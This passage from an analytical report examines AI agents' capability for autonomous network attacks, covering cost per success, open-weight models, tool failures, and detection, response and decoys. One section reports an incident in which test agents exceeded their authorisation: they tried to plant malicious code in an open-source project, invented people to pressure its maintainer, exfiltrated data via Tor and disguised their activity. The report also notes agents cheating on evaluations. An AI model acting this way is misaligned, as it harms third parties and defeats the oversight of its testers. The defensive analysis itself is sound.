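| *The Last Ones*: DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100 million tokens | About $1.19 |

At the Opus price, the 2.5 million tokens in AISI's time-horizon tests would cost about two dollars. The median Zero Energy runs cost $168 and $429, sums that are small for most criminal groups and would be trivial for an intelligence agency.

DeepSeek V4-Pro's run cost about a seventieth as much as the Opus run but got less far through the network, so a cheaper run doesn't necessarily mean a cheaper successful attack. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These comparisons are fairer because every run succeeded, but they cover only tasks that the cheaper model could solve.

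The price of one run also leaves out failed runs, infrastructure and human work. Irregular's *cost per success* is the earlier *c/p*, the model cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, which at least counts the failures. To include the rest, let *h* be the cost of the human work on each attempt. If the attacker spends *F* on servers, accounts and building the scaffold, and spreads this over *N* successful attacks, the full cost of each success is

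C = (c + h)/p + F/N

Suppose a run costs $85, an operator spends an hour on each attempt at $100 an hour, and 3 in 10 attempts succeed. If the attacker also spends $10,000 on preparation and carries out 20 successful attacks, each success costs about $1,117. All of these numbers except the $85 are assumptions, but in this example tokens account for only $283 of the total, so halving their price would reduce the cost per success by about 13%. An attacker with stolen keys, who paid nothing for tokens, would still spend about $833 per success. The model can therefore be a small part of the expense.

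An attacker can save more by using a more reliable model than a cheaper one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. At the easy level, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 14%. If both models cost the same per attempt, each success would cost 4.5 times as much with Sol. At the hard level, where Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts and Sol in 17%, it would cost 2.3 times as much. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, and a lower price per attempt doesn't help an attacker if every attempt fails.

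Whether cost deters an attack depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. The group that tried to reach the unreleased Claude model had earlier demanded $1.5–2.5 million for data stolen from one victim, enough to pay for well over a thousand attacks at $1,117 each. The same attack on a small shop that could pay only $500 would lose money. Lower costs therefore matter most to organisations once too small to be worth attacking. Anthropic makes a similar point about previously marginal targets.

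### Open-weight models

A provider's quotas, classifiers and bans work only while it controls access to the model. Nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. The published model is still trained to refuse some requests, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse that training. The models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI still completed the evaluation.

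Some attackers will still use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, as LAMEHUG did. The company can monitor requests and ban accounts, but an attacker who loses access can use the same model elsewhere.

How much this weakens the provider's limits depends on how far open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On 70 separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In *The Last Ones* it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

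DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by five months on the separate tasks, but probably by more than seven months on the long attack, *The Last Ones*. There it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the strongest at cyber tasks even when it came out. AISI treats comparisons on ranges like this one as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

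When the strongest models improve quickly, a model only a few months behind them can also be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attack code.

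Many attackers don't need the strongest model, though. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's cases from 2026 used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and relied on familiar methods such as phishing, using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched equipment. If GLM-5.2 can match a recent Opus model on separate cyber tasks, it could probably do much of the same work. A provider's ban may already do little more than delay such attacks while the attacker switches models. Provider limits still matter for attacks that need abilities like Astra's, but perhaps only until an open-weight model catches up.

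## Do tools and their errors still stop agents?

An agent with a working model, steady connections and enough money can still fail when it acts through tools. In tests from 2025, agents that wrote their own commands rarely captured anything important in a network of several machines. By December 2026, two models were building and repairing tools as they worked through AISI's hardest range. The tests used different networks and budgets as well as different models, so the size of the change is hard to measure. But the older studies describe the agents' failures in enough detail to show what newer models have to do better.

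### Four kinds of tool failure

Suppose an agent is trying to copy a file from a database server. It may lack a suitable tool, such as a program that can communicate with that kind of database. It may have the program but use it wrongly, for example by misplacing a quotation mark. It may run a correct command from a machine that can't reach the server, or under an account without permission to read the file. Or the command may create an empty file, which the agent mistakes for proof that it has the data.

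Some of these failures are easier for the agent to notice than others. A missing program or a badly formed command usually produces an error message, but a scan from the wrong machine can look normal and leave out the server that the agent needs. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success has no reason to try again.

### Letting software carry out the plan

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on attacks that cross several machines. The researchers built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines. They generated 30 of the layouts by algorithm and designed the other ten by hand, basing some on real breaches such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. In ten networks the attacker had to copy out important files, and in the other 30 it had to gain full control of key machines. All the weaknesses were publicly known kinds, and nobody defended the networks.

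Most earlier systems have the model write shell commands, which are typed instructions that the operating system runs. The best of those that Singer and colleagues tried was a simple scaffold running Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that a security expert had helped write. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks. The test was lenient because capturing one important file or machine in any of five attempts counted as success, though each attempt was limited to 75 minutes. The comparison lacked some of the strongest models of the time because OpenAI's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks.

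In the logs, 47–90% of what the agents did was irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. For example, they tried to exploit services that had no exploitable flaw. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine. Agents also got 6–41% of their tasks wrong, but the paper describes this once as a share of the relevant tasks and once as a share of all tasks. If half of an agent's tasks are relevant and all its errors are in those tasks, a 40% error rate means it failed 40% of the relevant tasks under the first description and 80% under the second.

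Singer and colleagues think that long outputs probably made it harder for the models to keep to a plan. One run of 108 commands left the model with 54,000 tokens of accumulated text, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

Their own system, Incalmo, gives the model five high-level actions to choose from: scan a network, move to another machine, gain further rights, search for information, and copy data out. Ordinary software, written in advance, turns each choice into commands. Other programs record what the agent has found, work out which machines it might reach next, and maintain contact with the machines it has captured.

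With the same Sonnet 4 model, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, and on all five attempts in 28 of them. It captured every important file or machine in nine networks, whereas the system that wrote shell commands never captured more than 24% of them in any network. The successful attacks took 12–54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. Using Incalmo, even the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 copied data from 25 databases in the Equifax network, where Sonnet 4 had obtained a single file when it wrote its own commands.

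### Where the limit lay

Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, quoted in Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention*, points out that the researchers had given the model better tools, clearer instructions and a structured environment, but hadn't made it smarter. This might suggest that the models could already plan an attack and just couldn't write the commands for it.

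Working tools alone were not enough, however. Singer and colleagues also tested a version of Incalmo that replaced its five large actions with 19 smaller ready-made ones, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. The models no longer had to write commands, yet none of the ten succeeded in any of the ten networks used for this test. They also struggled to combine many small actions into an attack, which Incalmo's larger actions did for them.

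Record-keeping helped too, but less. When the models kept the five large actions but lost access to the records and the list of possible routes, they succeeded in one to five fewer networks out of ten. Even with the full system, some models worked inefficiently. In one run, Haiku 3.5 lost 35 minutes by infecting all 15 of a network's external web servers twice.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out the actions as well as choosing them. It failed in all three networks tested when it replaced all of Incalmo's prewritten programs, but succeeded in all three when it replaced only the program for moving between machines. The model had at most ten exchanges to carry out each action, so some actions may have failed because of that limit. Still, the results suggest that the models could choose a sensible next goal and sometimes carry it out, but couldn't sustain the dozens of small,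 dependent operations that a whole attack needs.

The gain from 3 to 37 networks probably exaggerates what Incalmo would add elsewhere. The same team built Incalmo and the networks, and Incalmo relies on libraries of known exploits, so it would be much less useful against a flaw that those libraries don't cover. But the version with 19 small actions used the same exploits and still failed, so the libraries can't explain the whole gain.

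Even with Incalmo's better tools, the models failed on three networks, all of which required scans from both outside and inside. The models didn't seem to account for the fact that the same scan can give different results from a different machine, so they missed servers that were visible only from inside.

### Three places where agents got stuck

Ready-made software can hide errors that an agent would otherwise have to fix itself. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Singer and colleagues' approach in *Autonomous Adversary*. They tested agents that had to write their own commands and recover from their own mistakes, on a network that imitated a company's Windows computers and accounts.

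In the easier of two scenarios, the agent started with an ordinary user's rights on one workstation and had to read a protected file on another machine. In the harder one, it started with administrator rights on one machine and had to pass through a second, then take over the account of a domain administrator, who controls all the Windows machines in that part of the network. Some agents received a list of steps from a human expert, some wrote their own steps, and some received only the goal and had to explore the network before planning. The table gives the number of steps each model completed in its best run.

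| Model | Easier: expert's steps | Easier: own steps | Easier: goal only | Harder: expert's steps | Harder: own steps | Harder: goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
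| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | No result | No result | No result | No result |

Only the columns with an expert's steps allow a direct comparison between models, because in the other columns each agent wrote its own steps. DeepSeek's results also partly reflect errors at the company hosting the model, which rejected some requests.

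Three models could do everything the easier scenario required when told what to do next. Without that help, they needed far more time even when they did well. Sonnet 4.5 finished the expert's nine steps in 17 minutes, using 129,000 tokens. With only the goal, it worked for more than three hours, used 1.25 million tokens and failed to reach the protected file.

Mamun and colleagues found that one of three recurring bottlenecks was getting commands to run reliably on the intended machine, especially on machines between the foothold and the goal. In one run, an agent needed nine attempts to set up remote control of a machine, which took 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Most of the failed attempts used commands the target machine couldn't interpret.

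Agents also struggled to change credentials and identities. An agent often has to obtain someone else's password or access rights, and many agents assumed they had them when they didn't. One Sonnet 4.5 agent spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens, about a fifth of its run, on a search for credentials that found nothing. It then continued as if it had administrator access and tried an old password on a new machine. The password was invalid there, and the run ended before the agent reached its goal.

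The remaining bottleneck was that agents mistook partial results for success. An agent might see that a program had started and conclude that it had worked. Claude made a similar mistake in the GTG-1002 campaign when it reported credentials that didn't work.

A false success can do more harm than a visible failure, because it stops the agent from retrying. Suppose an agent repeats each step until it believes that the step has worked. If an attempt really works with probability *p*, and the agent always recognises a success but mistakes a fraction *f* of its failures for successes, the share of its "finished" steps that are really finished is

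q = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With *p* at 60% and *f* at 10%, *q* is about 94%, and the chance that ten steps are all really finished is about 52%. Raising *p* to 80% increases that chance to 78%, while cutting *f* to 1% instead increases it to 94%. In this invented example, the agent gains more from checking its results better than from using its tools better. The calculation assumes that the agent never discovers a false success later, which is too pessimistic for an agent that looks back for the cause when a later step fails.

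But an agent can sometimes recover from a missing tool or credential by choosing a route that doesn't need it. When Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 planned steps in the easier scenario, the step it missed was obtaining the administrator's credentials, and it found another way to the protected file.

### Measuring wasted effort

Lohrasbi and colleagues studied the same system in the same two scenarios and three modes. They added a sixth model, GPT-4o-mini, which made little progress because it couldn't produce instructions in the format the scaffold required. The two papers refer to the same public dataset and share several researchers, so the second is better understood as a closer look at this system than as independent confirmation.

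Their bottleneck score shows where a model used unusually many resources. For each step, they compare a model's tokens, attempts and time with the averages for all models on that step:

z = (x − μ) / σ

B = α[z_tokens]₊ + β[z_attempts]₊ + γ[z_time]₊

Here *x* is the amount the model used, *μ* is the average across models, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the models differ. The small plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so a model can't make up for wasted tokens by being quick. Lohrasbi and colleagues set the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* to 1.

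If the models averaged 40,000 tokens on a step, with a standard deviation of 10,000, a model that used 60,000 would score 2 for tokens. If it also made an average number of attempts and finished faster than average, its total would still be 2.

The score depends on which models are compared. If every model takes an hour and uses a million tokens on the same step, they all score zero, even though the step is hard. With only five models, none can score more than 2 on any of the three measures, however badly it does. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the step was easy or that the model succeeded.

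The score also can't measure steps that no agent reached. In the harder scenario, no agent following the expert's ten steps reached the last three, so the researchers' charts show only seven. The seventh step was to run code under the domain administrator's account, the eighth was to read the protected file, and the last two were cleanup. These agents therefore stopped at or before the switch to the administrator's account, and none achieved the purpose of the attack. The score can show which agents wasted the most effort up to that point, but it doesn't capture this more important failure.

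### What the judges blamed

Lohrasbi and colleagues had five other language models read the complete log of each selected run and choose one main reason the agent got stuck. All five models judged 29 of the runs, giving 145 verdicts. One other run lacks a full set of verdicts because a provider's safety filter blocked a judge's request.

In the easier scenario, when the agents had an expert's steps, the judges mostly blamed execution, such as badly formed commands. When the agents wrote their own steps, most judges blamed planning for all four models that the study compares most closely. This would suggest that an expert's plan removes the planning problem and leaves only execution.

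In the harder scenario, the pattern roughly reverses. The judges mostly blamed planning or a failure to recover from errors when agents had the expert's steps, and execution when agents used their own. Agents apparently still have to plan when given a list of steps, because they must work out what each step requires on a particular machine. All 20 judgments on these four models in this scenario found no meaningful adaptation, even though the agents had an expert's steps.

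Some errors would have stopped the agents even if every command had been correct. For example, agents repeatedly assumed that a credential for one part of the network would work in another. When it didn't, they tried it again with a different tool. A better tool can't help, because the account has no rights in that part of the network.

The judges also thought the scaffold contributed to the trouble in 72–100% of judgments, depending on the scenario and mode. The validator, which decides whether a step has worked, used the same model as the agent, so the two could easily share a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately rated how cautious the validator's explanations were, from 0 to 1, and gave explanations of failure 0.92 but explanations of success only 0.70.

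Mamun and colleagues had checked the validator's verdicts by hand in the runs with an expert's steps and found that they matched the criteria for success. Both findings could be right if some criteria were too easy to satisfy. For example, a validator can correctly confirm that a program has started, even though the attack also needs the program to connect to the attacker.

These diagnoses cover only each agent's best runs, so they can't show how often an average run fails in the same way. They are also uncertain, because no human checked them and at least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 runs by the four main models. The runs had no active defender, so an agent that tried the same invalid password many times lost only time and tokens. A defender might have noticed the repeated attempts.

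### Models that build their own tools

In Zero Energy, by contrast, the Astra models "built or repaired their own tools", according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security. They also got past the kind of obstacle that had stopped the older agents, since their goal was an administrator's credential.

This is strong evidence that a missing or broken tool no longer has to end an attack by the best models. It is weaker evidence about whether running commands on the wrong machine still stops them. The error in the range's configuration let the models reach protected services from their starting machine without first capturing the machines in between. They may therefore have avoided some of the work on intermediate machines that Mamun and colleagues found so unreliable.

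The results also don't show how often the models misread an output. The two models completed 23 runs and solved the range every time, so any false successes did not stop them. But in a 15-hour run, a model could easily make a mistake, notice it and go back. The published totals don't separate work lost to such mistakes from useful work.

Part of the improvement probably comes from larger token budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 58 times as many tokens as the longest run in Mamun and colleagues' tables, and an older model might have fixed more of its tools with that many. But more tokens don't seem to explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

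Sol's failure to complete Zero Energy suggests that the limit has moved to longer or less familiar tasks. On separate network-attack tasks, Irregular found that Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so Sol can use its tools well enough for most single tasks. It may have failed at Zero Energy because small failure rates compound over a long attack. But Zero Energy also required original research, so Sol may also have lacked an idea it needed.

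Irregular found that even Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. An agent that can write any program it can think of still lacks a suitable tool if it can't find a flaw for the program to exploit.

Weaker models still make the older mistakes. The small model behind the Toronto worm often wrote badly formed attack code, but the worm spread anyway. If an attacker has a cheap model and many easy targets, tool errors may remain common without stopping the attack.

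### What a like-for-like retest would show

Nobody seems to have run the Astra models on the older tests. The simplest retest would be to run both a new model and the old ones in Mamun and colleagues' scenarios, with the same scaffold and limits. If the new model usually read the protected file in the harder scenario, that would be good evidence that models had become better at using tools and changing identities. If it did so only with a much larger budget, the improvement would come more from extra attempts, so comparing models with unmatched budgets could be misleading.

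Researchers can test more directly whether tools are still the bottleneck by running the same model on Singer and colleagues' networks with and without Incalmo's high-level actions. For Sonnet 4, the actions raised success from 3 to 37 networks out of 40. If a current model succeeded in 37 networks when it wrote its own commands, Incalmo could add very little, and tool use would no longer be what limits attacks on networks of this kind. Success in only ten would mean that tools still hold the model back a great deal.

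This experiment is affordable. Testing two models with and without Incalmo, five times each on all 40 networks, would take 800 runs. At the original limits of 75 minutes and about $15 per run, the experiment would take at most 1,000 hours and cost at most about $12,000, and many runs could happen at once. Newer models may cost more per run, but probably not enough to make the experiment unaffordable.

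The researchers would need new networks of the same design, because the originals are public and newer models may have seen them in training. They should also check the state of the network before counting a success. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an agent's claim to have finished, or even a correct final answer, may not prove that it carried out the attack.

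To test whether task length now limits agents, the researchers could then lengthen the attacks without making any single step harder, and count the four kinds of tool failure separately. If an agent misread about one output in a hundred in both short and long attacks, the long ones would fail more often because they gave it more chances to make a mistake. If the error rate rose during an attack, the agent would probably be losing track of what it had already done, and better records might help it more than better tools.

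## Do detection and response stop agents in time?

When an agent tries a wrong password in an undefended test network, it loses only a little time. In a monitored network, the failed login also leaves a record that could lead defenders to remove the agent, but only if someone reads the record, recognises what it means and acts before the attack is over.

### From a log entry to containment

Suppose an agent uses a stolen password to log in to a file server at 2 a.m. The server records the login. Detection software compares it with the account owner's usual behaviour and raises an alert because the owner has never worked at night. The alert joins a queue in the security operations centre (SOC). An analyst checks what else the account has done, and someone with authority decides whether to act. If so, the team contains the intruder by blocking the account, cancelling its keys or isolating the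 machine.

If the alert counts as the moment of noticing, the defender's response time is a sum of four parts:

R = R_queue + R_investigation + R_decision + R_containment

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." Suppose the alert appears after one minute, waits 20 minutes in the queue, and takes 15 minutes to investigate. If the decision then takes an hour and containment takes four minutes, the intruder has 100 minutes in all. Making the decision in advance could save 60 of those minutes, while better detection software could save only one.

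Many companies haven't prepared for that decision. In TechRepublic's *Inside Microsoft’s Real-Time War Against Cybersecurity Threats*, Andrew Rapp, who directs incident response at Microsoft, said in 2025 that only 26% of organisations had a response plan and had rehearsed it.

Detection stops an attack only if someone acts on the alert. Otherwise *R* is infinite, and the attacker wins however small *D* is. Suppose a network logs 90% of attacks, its software raises alerts for 80% of those, and its team acts in time on half of the alerts. The network then stops 36% of attacks. Alerting on every logged attack would raise this to 45%, while acting in time on every alert would raise it to 72%.

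The first link is easy to neglect because a missing log produces no warning. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, a proposal for defending networks with the company's own products, argues that coverage matters more than the sophistication of the model analysing the data. For example, if a server's ownership records are out of date, an analyst may spend half an hour finding someone who knows whether the server's behaviour is normal.

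The response can also fail, because an intruder who holds three accounts and loses one is only delayed. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the agents set up several ways back into the network, so blocking the first stolen account would not have been enough.

### A constant hourly risk

A simple model shows how the length of an attack affects its chance of staying hidden. If the defender notices intruders at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that an intruder is still undetected after *t* hours is

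P = e^(−λt)

At a hypothetical detection rate of 0.1 per hour, or roughly 10% an hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in Zero Energy, would stay undetected about 21% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would stay undetected about 1% of the time.

However, an intruder only has to finish before the defender shuts it out, so being detected in the last *R* hours doesn't stop the attack. The chance that an attack of *T* hours succeeds is therefore e^(−λ(T−R)), or 100% if *R* is longer than *T*. The table shows this chance at the same 10% rate, assuming nothing else makes the attack fail.

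| Length of the attack | Defender responds at once | After 1 hour | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 59% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 15.4 hours | 21% | 24% | 71% | 100% |
| 42.6 hours | 1% | 2% | 5% | 16% |

A company that takes 12 hours to act would notice 79% of the 15.4-hour attacks before they finished, but stop only 29% of them. Cutting its response time to an hour would let it stop 76%, even if its detection didn't improve.

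In practice, the risk of detection varies, partly because some actions are much easier to notice than others. Scanning a thousand machines will probably leave a useful trace, but reading a file that a stolen account opens every day may not. Many companies also have fewer people watching the network at night.

If an intruder's chance of being detected depends on how many actions it takes rather than how long it spends, working faster doesn't help it stay hidden. Suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of alerting the defender. An attack of 300 actions then goes unnoticed about 22% of the time, whether it takes 5 hours or 15. A fast agent still benefits, because it gets more done between the alert and the response.

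Organisations also differ in how quickly they notice intruders, so using an average rate can be misleading. Suppose half of them notice intruders at a rate of 0.2 per hour and the other half never look at their logs. The average rate is still 0.1, but the 15.4-hour attack now goes unnoticed 52% of the time, and the 42.6-hour attack 50% of the time. Being slow makes little difference to an attacker who can find the organisations that don't check their logs.

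### Which tests included a defence

The published tests differ a great deal in what they put in the agent's way.

| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | AISI's *The Last Ones* | GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10 |
| None | Singer and colleagues' 40 networks | Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 with Incalmo and in 3 without it |
| None | Mamun and colleagues' Windows network | Three models finished the easier scenario when an expert supplied the steps |
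| Automated endpoint protection | AISI's Zero Energy | The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs |
| An AI agent that responds | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | The attack took a little over 12 hours against a strong defending model, and 4 hours 45 minutes against a weaker one |

Readers can easily mistake results from the undefended tests for results against a real company. For example, Microsoft's annual security report cites a 32-step attack in which Mythos and GPT-5.5 took over an entire simulated company. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) notes that the environment had no defenders.

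Endpoint protection can block a program it recognises as hostile within a fraction of a second, without waiting for a person to review it. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) can connect events that look harmless separately, such as a new login on one machine and an unusual search on another. Zero Energy tested agents only against automatic defences.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is a 2026 test with an active responder, although that responder was a model. If the delay in that single session was real, it could have given a second line of defence more time to notice the attack. At a hypothetical detection rate of 10% an hour, an attack lasting 4 hours 45 minutes goes unnoticed 62% of the time, compared with 30% for one lasting 12 hours. A defending agent that never removes the intruder might therefore still give people time to do so.

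Real intrusions involve real response teams, but published cases are mostly successful attacks, so they rarely give a success rate. A 2026 campaign run with Cairn, an open-source scaffold that attackers adopted that year, is a partial exception. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that Unit 42 traced 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and that the attackers got into or took data from 10 of them, about half. The organisations' defences presumably varied widely, so the figure doesn't show how well any particular kind of defence works.

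### How AISI found its own runaway tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

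On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

AISI responded quickly, but the alert came between two and three and a half days after the activity began on 25 July. An instant response would have shortened the incident by an hour at most. AISI's general monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI now plans monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run.

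An hour may also be close to the fastest a response team can act. AISI owned the machines, knew where the agents were running, and lost little by stopping a test. A hospital that suspects an intruder in its patient records has to weigh the intrusion against the harm of cutting off its doctors' access to those records.

Stopping the runs didn't remove everything the agents had left behind. One agent had publicly posted offers to collaborate with others and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the material, to remove what remained. After a real intrusion, a defender has to do the same kind of cleanup, or the next agent could start where the last one stopped.

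AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, with the developers' misuse classifiers switched off. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. It is better evidence about detection, since an organisation with its own security team took days to notice conduct it had not expected. AISI considers the incident alongside others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported.

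### A day of failed attempts

In an attack on universities in East Asia, an agent failed visibly for a long time before it got in. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes the campaign, which began on 8 September 2026 and which Amazon's security researchers later reconstructed. The operator gave agents running on Cairn a list of addresses and a one-line goal.

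At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours on a single database server without breaking into it. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, roughly 80 a minute, and none worked. Finally they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application. They went from exploring the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes.

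The failed password guesses could have given the university most of a day's warning, which would have been much more useful than an alert in the last 11 minutes. Blocking the guesses might not have protected the imaging application, because that doesn't fix a flaw in other software. But a team that noticed them could have blocked their source or looked for other services worth taking offline.

Amazon learned of the attack when it found that the attacker had left a Cairn server open to the internet. Such carelessness seems fairly common. Another security company found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels in October. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, one agent exposed its operator by accidentally starting a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read the attacker's instructions to the models. In the GTG-1002 case, the provider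 noticed the attack. Such discoveries can protect later victims but often come too late for the first ones.

### Do bursts of activity give agents away?

In November 2026, several organisations reported that attacking agents are noisy. Their evidence comes mainly from ARTEX, an open-source scaffold published in July that state hackers and criminals soon adopted. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes one of Microsoft's examples, in which a China-aligned group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to Microsoft accounts, at a peak rate of 2,900 a minute.

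The scaffold's design helps explain the noise. In ARTEX, a planning agent gives short instructions to working agents, which run attacks in parallel and record what they find. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese account of Microsoft's analysis, a success immediately brings in more agents for the next stage. The traffic therefore comes in bursts, which Microsoft considers the most reliable sign of ARTEX.

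Google observed a similar pattern in one ARTEX sequence, which produced 27 events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Britain's NCSC says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises organisations to improve detection of high-volume bursts. Palo Alto Networks' November findings are also consistent with this pattern, since the methods in its Cairn cases included trying large numbers of passwords.

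This is good evidence that common scaffolds were noisy in late 2026 when attackers ran them with the usual settings. It is weaker evidence that agents in general are noisy, because researchers mostly study attacks that someone has found. Suppose half of all agent attacks are loud and defenders find 90% of them, while the other half are quiet and defenders find 10%. Loud attacks would then make up 90% of known cases.

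A defender also needs to know how often bursts occur when there is no attack. Backups, software tests and a company's own AI agents can produce hundreds of events in a minute. A burst from a receptionist's computer to the company's servers would be far more suspicious than one on a public website, where automated scanning never stops. Exabeam's Sally Vincent, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, recommends watching for unfamiliar tools and unusual access to data as well as changes in volume. These signs can expose an intruder who uses valid passwords and legitimate software.

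Agents' attacks may not stay noisy. Google expects them to become stealthier, and the NCSC warns that future scaffolds may have stealth built in. One agent in AISI's incident already showed some sign of concealment. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

Even so, defenders gain something by forcing agents to be quiet, because staying hidden slows an attack down. At ten attempts a minute, the 151,000 logins would have taken more than ten days. This only works if defenders watch closely enough to detect faster attacks.

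### Decoys

Signals from decoys are easier for a defender to interpret than a burst. A honeypot imitates a whole system, while a honeytoken is a smaller decoy, such as a false password or document, that no employee has reason to use. The NCSC recommends placing honeytokens where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Honeytokens can provide early warning and use up some of the agent's time and attempts. Ireland's cyber security centre expects agents to run into such traps often, because agents work methodically and currently operate for speed rather than stealth.

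Decoys' main advantage is that they produce few false alarms. If a detection rule wrongly flags 1% of a company's 5,000 computers each day, it produces 18,250 false alerts a year. If one real intrusion that year sets off one alert, an analyst has to find it among all the others. With a decoy that employees touch by accident twice a year and the intruder touches once, one alert in three is real, and the company can respond to all three immediately.

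Microsoft reports that decoys reduced attack traffic and detected agents accurately in its ARTEX cases. It sells decoys of this kind, so independent tests are stronger evidence. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) independently tests decoys operated by a language model. The model makes up a plausible reply to each request, and there is no real system behind it for an attacker to take over.

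The researchers used five inexpensive models to build decoys, or honeypots, of 16 web applications. They then had three kinds of agent attack them: a simple one of their own, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent received a description of the application and a goal, such as deleting a table from a database. It could give up if the goal seemed impossible, and in most runs it could also report that it had found a honeypot. Each run had a budget of $10.

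As a check, the same agents attacked real versions of the applications, some vulnerable and some secure. Without this check, an agent that labels everything a honeypot would seem very good at spotting them. Such an agent would also abandon real systems it could have broken into, so agents that are too suspicious of decoys may help defenders.

The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to a decoy run by a model and 30.7 to a simpler decoy that followed fixed rules. In most cases they identified the model-run decoys well under 40% of the time, and these decoys usually cost less to run than the agents attacking them. When Vero and colleagues told the decoy to convince agents that the application was secure, the agents stayed much longer. Some changes that made a decoy reply faster also made agents more likely to recognise it.

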